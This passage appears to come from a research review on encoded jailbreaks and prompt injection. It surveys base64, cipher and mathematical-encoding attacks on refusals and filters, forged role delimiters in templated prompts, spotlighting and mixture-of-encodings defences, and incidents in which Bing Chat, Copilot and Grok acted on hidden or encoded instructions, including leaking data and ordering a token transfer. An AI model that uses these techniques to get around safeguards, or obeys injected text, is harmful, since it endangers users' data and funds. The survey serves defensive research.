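Base64 attempts succeeded 17% of the time, and the main protection was the models' own refusals. The moderation filter let through 93% of the attempts, and the models decoded almost all of those. A developer who knew only the overall success rate might credit the filter, but it would do little to compensate if they switched to a model that refused less. With the appeal to authority, the filter stopped over a third of attempts, but the models carried out about half of the requests they recovered.

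The stages overlap somewhat. Tafreshian counts both filter blocks and immediate refusals by the model as failures to pass, so the first figure partly measures the model's refusals. It is also hard to tell from a short refusal whether the model decoded the request first. One passage in the paper attributes the results to GPT-4o alone, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses only when calculated from all 939 attempts on the three models.

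### Why the success rates disagree

Small changes in a prompt can matter more than the choice of encoding. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models 520 AdvBench requests encoded in base64. On one model, a version of Zephyr 7B, the encoded requests succeeded 96% of the time when the prompt included one extra sentence and 0% of the time when it didn't. With the extra sentence, the model also gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests in plain text.

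The 96% is also hard to reconcile with Handa and colleagues' result, in which an 8B model decoded no base64. It would be surprising if an older 7B model had understood nearly everything. Machado and colleagues had another model rate each answer's harmfulness on a five-point scale. An answer can be harmful without addressing the hidden request, so some of these successes may not have involved any decoding.

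The base64 results from these studies look like this:

| Study | Model | Requests | Plain text | Base64 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 3% | 3% | The researchers |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 | 32 | 3% | 34% | The researchers |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude v1.3 | 32 | 0% | 38% | The researchers |
| Handa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 | 0% | 10% | GPT-4o-mini |
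| Handa and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50 | 8% | 46% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Handa and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 48% | 44% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Handa and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 66% | 16% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Machado and colleagues | Zephyr 7B (one version) | 520 | 80% | 96% | A safety classifier |

It is reasonably safe to compare plain text with base64 in the same row, but not to compare one study with another, because the studies used different models, requests, surrounding prompts and definitions of success. Even the plain-text column isn't uniform, since Handa and colleagues added a sentence to each request to encourage the model to answer.

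Encoding isn't especially effective when ordinary users attack a small model. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack an Italian 7B model, mostly in Italian. Encoding and obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate among seven families of technique. Students who used no technique succeeded in 6.4% of conversations. But the encoding and obfuscation category includes misspellings, paraphrases and rare languages as well as base64.

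### Harmful requests as mathematics

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compared six ways to give a harmful request a mathematical form. In three, a second language model rewrote the request as a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. The other three followed fixed rules that added mathematical notation and left most of the original wording in place. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, with GPT-5-Nano as the judge.

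The rewritten requests succeeded 46% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 10% for the unaltered requests. The researchers tried the rule-based versions on only four models, where they averaged 11%, compared with 8% for the unaltered requests and 56% for the rewritten ones. Adding notation therefore made little difference overall, although one rule-based method raised GPT-4o-Mini's rate from 13% to 30%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all three rule-based methods succeeded less often than the unaltered requests.

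Only the rule-based methods resemble encoding in the software sense, because they can be reversed by a known rule. A rewrite by another model changes the request's content as well as its form, and no decoder can restore the original wording exactly. The successful methods are closer to elaborate paraphrase. Their success supports a broad version of mismatched generalisation, in which refusals depend on how a request is phrased, but it provides little evidence about base64 or HTML entities.

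### Does encoding make the answers worse?

An answer to an encoded request may be useless. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, and much of the early concern about ciphers rested on similar measures. Later researchers studied how much ability a model loses when jailbroken, which they call the jailbreak tax.

In work at Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. Because the questions were harmless, refusals did not interfere with the measurement. Loss here means the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears, so a fall from 60% to 45% is a 25% loss.

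Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the test, lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

Earlier work had found larger losses. Zhu and colleagues report that Nikolić and colleagues (2025) tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku and found losses ranging from almost nothing to over 90%. The losses above 90% came from attacks in which another model rephrases the request, so they aren't evidence about ciphers. Souly and colleagues (2024) found that many jailbroken answers complied in form but were poor. Guo's finding that models reasoned badly in ciphers they could translate accurately is more relevant to ciphers.

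The results are compatible if most of the loss comes from decoding, which strong models do more easily. In transcripts from three Claude models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy on the questions (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question, most of which invited the model to reason before answering, and kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark. A model that first translates the question and then reasons in plain English can avoid the difficulty that Guo identified.

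The loss also depended on the type of task. Averaged across the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent on a longer task lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Earlier studies could therefore have found large losses even on strong models if their tasks were demanding enough.

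The multiple-choice format probably makes the losses look smaller than they would be on open questions, because a model that can't read a question can still guess. If a model normally scores 60% on four-option questions, random guessing would lower its score to 25%, a relative loss of 58% rather than 100%.

For most of these ciphers, an attacker's main obstacle is the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models, rather than the loss of ability. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past these classifiers. Some complex ciphers evaded them on between 52% and 92% of a small set of harmful prompts, but the model lost about a third of its ability. The most effective attack in the study wasn't a cipher and barely reduced the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

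### Ability against safety training

A stronger model decodes more encoded requests, which gives more of them a chance to get past its refusals. Safety training that covers encoded text counteracts this by lowering the share of decoded requests the model answers.

Base64 requests succeeded 3% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 34% with GPT-4 and 10% with GPT-4o. The rise seems to come from greater ability, since GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read the requests. Ability can't explain the later fall, because GPT-4o read them perfectly. The figures come from two studies, so the exact size of the fall means little, but Tafreshian's results are consistent with it. In 2025, three large models decoded nearly every base64 request that reached them and refused most of them.

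Attacks that use less familiar ciphers have tended to succeed more often on more capable models. Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that invented letter ciphers didn't work even with more than ten examples. Rivasseau reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) that such ciphers drew harmful answers from some newer models and gibberish from older ones. The tests used five samples per setting, with the models' reasoning switched off.

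Newer models don't always refuse encoded requests more reliably than older ones. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested three kinds of mathematical rewriting, which got past GPT-4o-Mini's refusals 56% of the time on average and GPT-5's 24% of the time. The average was 59% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 62% for the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Differences between developers seem to matter at least as much as general ability, as they did in 2023, when Claude 2 could read ASCII but refused harmful requests written in it. Part of GPT-5's advantage may come from a filter, because OpenAI blocks some requests before they reach the model.

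Developers may not need to add every cipher to safety training. Yuan and colleagues noticed in early tests that models given only cipher text tended to translate it into ordinary language. If a model writes out the decoded request before answering, its safety training covers that text, and it can refuse as usual. Many current models reason in plain language by default, which may help explain why they refuse encoded requests they can easily read.

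Mismatched generalisation therefore seems to explain part of the problem. GPT-4o could read base64, ROT13 and the word-substitution cipher about equally well, yet it gave more unsafe answers in the two less familiar ones. The theory doesn't explain why unsafe examples mattered so much in CipherChat, or why merely describing plain English as a cipher worked. A direct test would be to add refusals in one encoding to an open model's safety training and see whether the model also refuses in other encodings it can read. Wei and colleagues called for open replications of safety-trained models so that researchers could study such questions.

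## Does escaping or encoding untrusted text stop a model from obeying it?

HTML escaping does little to stop a model from obeying untrusted text, because it leaves plain English instructions unchanged. Encoding the text in base64 and telling the model to treat it as data has worked much better in tests. But encoding makes some tasks harder for the model, and part of its success may come from models being unable to read the encoded text.

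Unlike in the previous section's jailbreaks, the attacker here writes only part of the prompt, and the developer can rewrite that part before it reaches the model.

### HTML escaping in prompt templates

Developers often build prompts from a template with a slot for the document or e-mail, which a templating engine fills. In Handlebars, a widely used engine, a slot with two braces on each side, `{{document}}`, HTML-escapes the text, and a slot with three braces inserts it raw. The Handlebars documentation presents the escaped slot as the safe default, which makes sense for web pages. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether the escaped slot also protects a prompt.

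The study concerns forged role delimiters. If a prompt marks the developer's turn with a tag, an attacker can put the same tag in a document, followed by an instruction, and the model may mistake the instruction for the developer's. Handlebars escapes angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks, apostrophes and equals signs, but not square brackets, colons or the hashes that mark headings in Markdown.

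Rashidi first worked out, without running any model, which delimiters escaping leaves unchanged. Every delimiter in ChatML (from OpenAI), Llama 3 and XML-style tags contains angle brackets, so none survive (a survival rate of 0.00). Another format marks turns with a speaker's name and a colon, and another uses Markdown headings. All of their delimiters survive (1.00), and the forged text is identical in both kinds of slot. Llama 2 mixes square and angle brackets, and two of its six kinds of delimiter survive (0.33). These results depend only on which characters Handlebars rewrites, so they are the same for every model.

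### How the models responded

Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The trials used 16 scenarios from eight kinds of application, such as customer support and translation. In each scenario, the developer's instructions contained a secret and told the model not to reveal it, and the attacker controlled one field. One attack told the model to abandon its task and print a marker, and printing the marker counted as a hijack. The other asked for the secret. Rashidi tested each attack in the six delimiter styles and without delimiters, in both kinds of slot. The whole set was run three times. In trials without an attack, no model printed a marker or a secret.

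The results for GPT-4o mini are the most informative, because attacks on it often succeeded but left room for escaping to make a difference. It was hijacked at these rates:

| Delimiter style | Survival rate | Raw slot | Escaped slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare instruction) | n/a | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
| Names and colons | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
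| ChatML | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping made a large difference to the Llama 2 and Llama 3 styles, a smaller difference to XML-style tags, and none where all the delimiters survived. Each percentage comes from 48 trials, which were only 16 scenarios run three times each with the models' randomness set to zero. The fall from 56% to 12% is therefore roughly equivalent to a drop from nine scenarios to two.

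Escaping had less room to change the results for the other models, which followed the hijack instruction in nearly all raw trials or in none. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed it in 97% of raw trials and 91% of escaped ones, and almost all of the difference came from the Llama 2 style, where the rate fell from 88% to 52%. GPT-4.1 mini followed it in 96% of raw trials and 94% of escaped ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed it or revealed the secret.

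The secret was harder to extract from the other models too. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 33% of raw trials and 29% of escaped ones, GPT-4.1 mini in 35% and 29%, and GPT-4o mini in 13% of both. None of these differences is statistically significant, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's results match the pattern expected from the survival rates. Its leak rate fell from 50% to 35% with the Llama 3 style and didn't change with the two styles that escaping doesn't alter.

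The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of slot. Newer models weren't necessarily safer, since GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to hijack as GPT-3.5 Turbo. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports similar results from a public competition, in which participants succeeded against all 13 models they attacked, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

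Claude Haiku 4.5 is vulnerable to some attacks despite its perfect score. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it and 18 other models as agents on longer tasks with access to a command shell. Attacks succeeded against every model, and the lowest success rate was 3.2%.

### Did the models read the entities as tags?

Earlier sections showed that models can decode many formats, so a model might read `&lt;` as an angle bracket and treat an escaped tag as a real one. GPT-4o mini's 75% hijack rate with escaped XML-style tags does not establish this, because a bare instruction succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials on the three susceptible models. GPT-4o mini could have ignored the entities and obeyed the English after them.

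Rashidi would have needed to compare escaped delimiters with deleted ones, or with meaningless strings of similar length, to tell these explanations apart. If the escaped delimiters produced more hijacks, that would suggest the model recognised them as tags.

On GPT-4o mini, a bare instruction succeeded in 88% of raw trials, more often than attacks with forged ChatML (15%), Llama 2 (33%) or Llama 3 (56%) delimiters. The comparison is confounded because Rashidi also put the developer's instructions in matching delimiters, which may have helped the model recognise those instructions. Escaping may have made the forgeries more obvious, since the prompt then contained real tags for the developer's text and entities for the attacker's. That would explain why escaped Llama 3-style attacks succeeded much less often than a bare instruction in an unmarked prompt. Rashidi never tested a bare instruction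 inside a Llama 3-style prompt, so we can't tell from these trials whether that explanation is right.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why bare instructions work so well. They trained probes to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role's tags surrounded a passage. They trained the probes only on identical text in different tags, so the probes couldn't rely on style. They then put real users' messages inside tags for tool output, which a model should treat as information only. In four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. The models seem to identify the source of a text largely by its style.

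This also affected what models did. Ye and colleagues placed the same command to leak a file in web pages, varied the wording around it, and made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to obey. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probes' measure of similarity to a user's message, and 70% of the time when it scored highest. A plain statement that the text came from the user was one of the most effective ways to raise the score, and HTML escaping does nothing to prevent this.

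### Delimiters as special tokens

Rashidi sent each completed prompt to the model as a single user message, so forged delimiters arrived as ordinary text. Some software that runs open models converts the same characters into the reserved tokens that mark real turns. Rashidi expects a raw slot to be more dangerous with such software and calls the measured gap a conservative lower bound.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) put forged delimiters in a tool's output and gave open models the same characters either as reserved tokens or as ordinary fragments of text. On three of four model families, the reserved tokens raised attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, attacks that called for a harmful action succeeded 98% of the time with reserved tokens and 40% with ordinary fragments. Attacks with ordinary fragments succeeded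 less often than those with plain-word role labels, which succeeded 52% of the time, much as some of Rashidi's forged delimiters were less effective than no delimiters.

In the fourth family, by contrast, the reserved tokens added at most 8 points on Qwen3-8B, because the model could recognise a forged turn by reasoning about its text. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the tokens added 50 points on harmful actions.

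Zhan and colleagues didn't test HTML escaping, but it should prevent the tokeniser from producing the reserved token for an angle-bracket delimiter, because it changes the delimiter's characters before tokenisation. In systems that convert delimiter text into reserved tokens, escaping could therefore block more attacks than it did in Rashidi's trials, although delimiters with no characters that escaping changes would still get through.

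A common tokeniser setting splits special tokens in untrusted text into ordinary fragments. This is closer to escaping in the usual sense, because the tokeniser creates the special tokens. But Zhan and colleagues found that in 33 of 67 distinct configurations among popular chat models, the setting misses the tokens that mark tool output, where agents receive much of their untrusted text. Attackers can also regain most of the success they lose to the setting by searching for substitute tokens.

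### Escaping for the parser in front of the model

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI applications, uses HTML escaping in a different way. Its templates can contain XML tags that separate the system's message from the user's, and an XML parser reads the completed template and turns it into a list of messages. If a user's text contained the right tags, it could close the user's message and open a new one with the system's authority. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) explains that the toolkit therefore escapes all inserted text by default. The parser finds the boundaries between messages, then decodes the text inside them:

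```
inserted text        <b>hello</b>
in the template      &lt;b&gt;hello&lt;/b&gt;
sent to the model    <b>hello</b>   (inside the user's message)
```

This escaping is correct by the standard of the first section, so the attacker can't create a new message. But the model still receives the attacker's original characters. Microsoft says the escaping prevents the prompt injection attack, but it only blocks the forged message, not an instruction that stays inside the user's message.

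The process Microsoft describes for Semantic Kernel also limits how widely Rashidi's percentages apply. Rashidi names Semantic Kernel as a major user of Handlebars, but under that process the entities never reach the model. Rashidi's trials are a better guide to applications that send the completed template directly to a model.

The toolkit also supports Liquid templates, in which each message begins with a role name and a colon. HTML escaping would leave these markers intact. A 2024 code change by the contributor LittleLittleCloud, *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Liquid Templates*, made the toolkit replace colons in inserted text with the entity `&#58;` and restore them after separating the messages. This follows the rule of escaping for the specific sink, which here is the template parser.

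Anthropic's documentation recommends a related precaution, putting untrusted text in a JSON object where possible. JSON escapes quotation marks with backslashes, so an attacker can't end the quoted string by typing one. A JSON parser follows this rule exactly, but a language model has to learn in training that text inside the quotes is data. Developers try to teach this. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on OpenAI's rules for its models, quotes a default that they should treat instructions in quoted text, JSON or XML as information.

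### Marking text as data

Instead of trying to remove an attacker's control characters, a developer can change the appearance of all untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to do this. Delimiting puts markers at the two ends of a document, datamarking puts a marker between words, and encoding rewrites the whole document:

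```
original       The meeting is at noon.
delimiting     << The meeting is at noon. >>
datamarking    The^meeting^is^at^noon.
encoding       VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=
```

With encoding, the application uses ordinary code to convert the document to base64. The system prompt states that the document is in base64 and includes instructions to decode and summarise it, and not to change task because of anything in the document. The model decodes the document itself and returns a normal summary.

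Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injected instruction to reply with only one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and base64 to 0.0%. When the task was to answer questions about a document, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with base64.

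The test was easy for the defense in some respects. The injections were all variations on one simple instruction, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it completely took over the reply, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly why spotlighting works.

Delimiting has an obvious weakness, which is that an attacker who learns the closing marker can include it in the document. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new random marker for each prompt. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is

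1 / N^k

The chance of guessing five random characters from a set of 30 is about one in 24 million. Delimiting hasn't been enough on newer models either. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports attack success rates above 20% without a defence and above 10% with delimiters.

The choice of encoding matters too. Applying ROT13 twice restores the original text, so an attacker could write the injection in ROT13 and the application would convert it to plain English. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend base64, which they call a one-way transformation that the attacker can't control. Anyone can decode base64, so "one-way" is too strong. But encoding text in base64 a second time doesn't restore the original, and base64 output contains no spaces, so an attacker would find it much harder to make the application output readable instructions.

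### A defence that works on a model that can't read

Hines and colleagues advise developers to use base64 only with the most capable models. GPT-4 performed about as well on most of their benchmark tasks with base64 input, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse because it often decoded the text incorrectly. The attack rates of 0.0% and 1.8% come from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model can't follow an instruction it can't read, so these low rates are weak evidence that the model recognised the text as data.

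As with encoded jailbreaks, the overall success rate doesn't show whether an attack failed because the model couldn't read the text or because it read the text and didn't obey. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a related problem with standard prompt injection tests. They count a defence as successful when the model doesn't carry out an injected instruction, whether the model processed the instruction correctly as part of the document or ignored text that the user needed. When the researchers separated these two outcomes, they found that models often became safer by ignoring more of the text.

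Another version of spotlighting also seems to work partly by disrupting the text. Google DeepMind inserted special markers every eight characters in e-mails and warned the model about them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction. The model could still summarise the e-mail fairly well, but was less likely to respond to the words that would have triggered the attack.

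### Three copies of the same text

The mixture of encodings defence is meant to give the protection of base64 without the loss of quality. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) give the model the same task three times, with the document first in plain text, then in base64, and then in a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. They then combine the three answers.

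For a task with fixed labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, the method adds up the probabilities the model gives each label and picks the label with the highest total. Suppose an injection in a negative review tells the model to call it positive, and the model obeys only when it reads the plain copy. The probabilities might look like this:

| Copy | Positive | Negative |
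|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Base64 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Caesar cipher | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Total | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The correct label, negative, wins. For open-ended tasks such as summarising, the model gets a fourth prompt containing the three answers and writes a final answer based on them.

The researchers tested attacks on emails, tables, news articles and programming questions, using 50 kinds of injection from an existing benchmark, BIPIA. The first three columns below show the attack success rate, and the last two show scores on MMLU, a large set of academic multiple-choice questions, and MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages.

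| Model and defence | E-mails | Tables | Articles | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 14.3% | 34.5% | 25.4% | 83.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4, base64 | 3.4% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 44.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4, Caesar | 2.2% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 63.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4, mixture | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 77.2 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o, none | 12.0% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 79.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o, base64 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 64.9 | 5.2 |
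| GPT-4o, Caesar | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o, mixture | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75.5 | 52.0 |

Base64 protected both models well, but GPT-4o's mathematics score fell from 53.1 to 5.2. The mixture recovered almost all of the lost score and had a lower attack success rate than Base64. Attacks on programming questions succeeded less than 8% of the time without a defence and almost never with any of the three encodings.

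How much encoding lowers the quality of answers depends heavily on the task. GPT-4 answered reading-comprehension questions and classified film reviews as well in base64 as in plain text, which fits Hines and colleagues' results. It did worse in base64 on academic questions, mathematics, translation and general knowledge. The prompts for encoded text told the models to reply with only the answer, so they couldn't write out the decoded text first. Quality would probably drop less for models that reason before they answer, and for newer models that decode base64 almost perfectly.

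The results also suggest roughly how much of the protection came from models reading the encoded text poorly. With base64, GPT-4's score on a separate summarising task fell by only 8%, from 41.1 to 37.9, but attacks on news articles succeeded about two-thirds less often. Summarising scores are only a rough measure of how much a model has read, but GPT-4 evidently understood most of the encoded text and still obeyed it less. The summarising score of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, fell by 36%, so poor reading probably explains more of its protection.

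On Qwen, the mixture also gave less protection than base64 alone. Attacks on e-mails, tables and articles succeeded 5.3%, 8.2% and 7.8% of the time with the mixture, compared with 1.5%, 1.0% and 5.7% with base64. One of the mixture's three copies is unencoded, and it has more influence on the answer when the model reads the encoded copies badly. This restores quality but can also let an injection through.

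The mixture costs about 3.5 times as much to run as an undefended model, compared with 1.3 times for base64 alone. It also suits only tasks where the model's output is text. If the model could send e-mail or delete files while processing the plain copy, an injected instruction could take effect before the method combined the answers.

### Spotlighting as a product

Microsoft announced spotlighting, a protection for AI applications, at its Build conference in 2025. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation describes it as a preview feature that is off by default. Spotlighting encodes documents in base64, which adds tokens and can push a large document over the input limit. The model sometimes mentions the base64 in its reply without being asked, and Microsoft suggests turning the feature off if this bothers users. The company doesn't present spotlighting as a complete solution. Microsoft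 (2025) warns that indirect injection is a risk any time an attacker controls part of a model's input.

### Why the same encoding can carry data or instructions

The same Microsoft service uses base64 to protect documents and lists encoded text in a user's message as a type of attack. It can do both because base64 doesn't indicate whether its contents are data or instructions. The model has to determine that from the rest of the prompt.

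In spotlighting, the system prompt tells the model to decode the document but not obey it. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, describes attackers who do the opposite by combining encoded text with a request to decode and obey it. This helps a jailbreak because models normally follow users' requests, but an indirect injection works only if the model mistakes the request for a legitimate one.

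Who does the encoding also matters. With spotlighting, the developer's code encodes everything in the document, including any request to comply, so all the readable instructions around the base64 come from the developer or the user. An attacker who puts base64 in an unprotected document can explain in plain English next to it what the model should do.

The developer's instructions can't guarantee that a model stops after decoding. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) reports tests in which a model received base64 text as a riddle that it was only supposed to decode. In some cases, the model did more than decode it.

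Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to the telephone network's control tones. The tones used different frequencies from speech, which kept speech from interfering with them by accident but didn't stop callers from imitating them deliberately. Base64 encoding likewise makes untrusted text look different from the developer's instructions, but the difference disappears once the model decodes the text.

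This may matter more for models that write out their reasoning. They might copy the decoded document into that reasoning, where an injected command would appear in plain English next to the model's own plans. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to identify a speaker by style, so they might again mistake the command for a user's. The base64 results above come from models that didn't reason this way by default, so they don't show whether the protection would hold for models that do.

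## Have deployed systems acted on encoded instructions?

Deployed systems have acted on encoded instructions, though most known cases are researchers' demonstrations. The main exception is a theft in May 2026, when a Morse code message reportedly led a trading bot to send 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens to a stranger.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. In the Edge browser's sidebar, Bing Chat could read the page the user was viewing. The researchers wrote instructions into HTML comments, which browsers don't display, in files on their own computers. One set of instructions, which told the chatbot to steer the user towards a malicious link, worked both in plain English and in base64.

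Bing Chat decoded the text and acted on it. The page included a plain-English instruction to decode the string, but none to treat the result as a new instruction, so the researchers were surprised that Bing Chat followed it. The plain-English instruction was written as if it came from the system, and some of its apparent authority may have carried over to the decoded text.

The experiment shows that a product in public use could fail this way. The researchers didn't report a success rate, which they thought would be hard to measure in open-ended conversations with a system they couldn't control. The base64 also didn't have to get past a filter. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but it didn't seem to apply the same check to web pages, and the unencoded version of the attack had already worked.

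Greshake and colleagues expected that later models might decode encoded text without being told to. The models that answered Christopher's ROT13 message did so.

### Text that only the model can read

Base64 is visible to a reader, but Unicode also contains a block of "tag" characters that most software doesn't display. Each one mirrors an ordinary character, so the letter A (U+0041) has an invisible counterpart at U+E0041. Tag characters were meant to label the language of a text, and their main legitimate use today is in three flag emojis. The flag of Wales, for example, is a black flag followed by the invisible letters "gbwls".

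On 11 January 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated a prompt injection written in Unicode tag characters against ChatGPT. Cisco reported in a blog post about the technique that a Twitter user quickly found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was vulnerable too. At that point there was little sign of anyone using the technique in real attacks.

According to Cisco, the tokeniser splits each invisible tag character into pieces, and the model attends only to the meaningful one. This is plausible because UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, encodes each tag letter as four bytes. The first three are the same for the whole alphabet, and the fourth follows alphabetical order. Erziev suggested that a similar pattern lets models read Byzantine musical symbols.

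Unlike base64, tag characters can be invisible on screen, so a user who copies a prompt from a website may check it carefully and still paste in an instruction they never saw. Asking a person to approve the text doesn't help if part of it isn't displayed.

A model can also encode text in tag characters. In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, put a user's private information into a link as invisible text. According to his account of the attack, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, clicking the link would send the information to a third party. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time The Hacker News reported it in *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024).

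A case from February 2025 is weaker evidence. Grok 3 searched X (formerly Twitter) for relevant posts when it answered questions. Willison (2025) quotes a user, Fabian Stelzer, who found that a post could make Grok answer a nonsense phrase with a haiku advertising a product. Part of the post was in obscure Unicode characters that look like English letters, but the post also described the desired behaviour in plain English, so Grok may not have decoded anything. The case still shows that a stranger's post could change what Grok wrote.

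### Grok and Bankrbot

Bankrbot is a trading agent on X that accepts orders in ordinary English. Its maker, Bankr, automatically creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had one. According to Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. The fullest account is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The attacker reportedly first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a token associated with Bankr's paid tier, and then posted a message to Grok in Morse code, possibly combined with other formatting tricks. Grok's public reply translated the message into plain English, tagged Bankrbot and included an order to send the tokens, which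 Bankrbot carried out. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and their X account disappeared within minutes.

The transfer clearly happened. It is recorded on the public ledger of Base, the network that carried it, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement in which Bankr acknowledges that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction". The evidence that the attacker used Morse code is weaker, because the attacker's post is gone and CryptoSlate had to reconstruct it from what other people wrote on X.

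Many later accounts repeat the story without adding independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* cites two reports and qualifies almost every sentence with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. An academic paper, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), cites CryptoSlate. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that Grok posted that it had suffered a prompt injection, but a chatbot that searches X could have repeated this from other users' posts.

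### How much money, and how much came back

Published estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000, all for the same 3 billion tokens valued at different prices. BeInCrypto and Live Bitcoin News both give the most specific figure, about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The sale of so many tokens made the price unstable for a while, which may explain some of the differences.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. At the transfer price, 80% is about $139,000 and the rest is about $35,000, but the attacker had already sold the tokens, so the returned funds may not have been worth exactly that. Some reports describe the remaining 20% as an informal bug bounty. A group called the DRB Task Force rejects this and calls the incident theft. It says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after community members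 had found out who he was.

### Decoding and authority

Grok turned a message that Bankrbot had no reason to act on into one that it would act on. The plug-in described in the first section similarly decoded a visitor's comment that the website had escaped. In both cases, one component made the text active and another then acted on it.

Bankrbot acted on the order because it appeared under Grok's name, not because it had been written in Morse code. If the attacker had posted it in plain English, it would have come from the attacker's own account, which had no authority over Grok's wallet. Any other way of getting Grok to write the words would presumably have worked as well.

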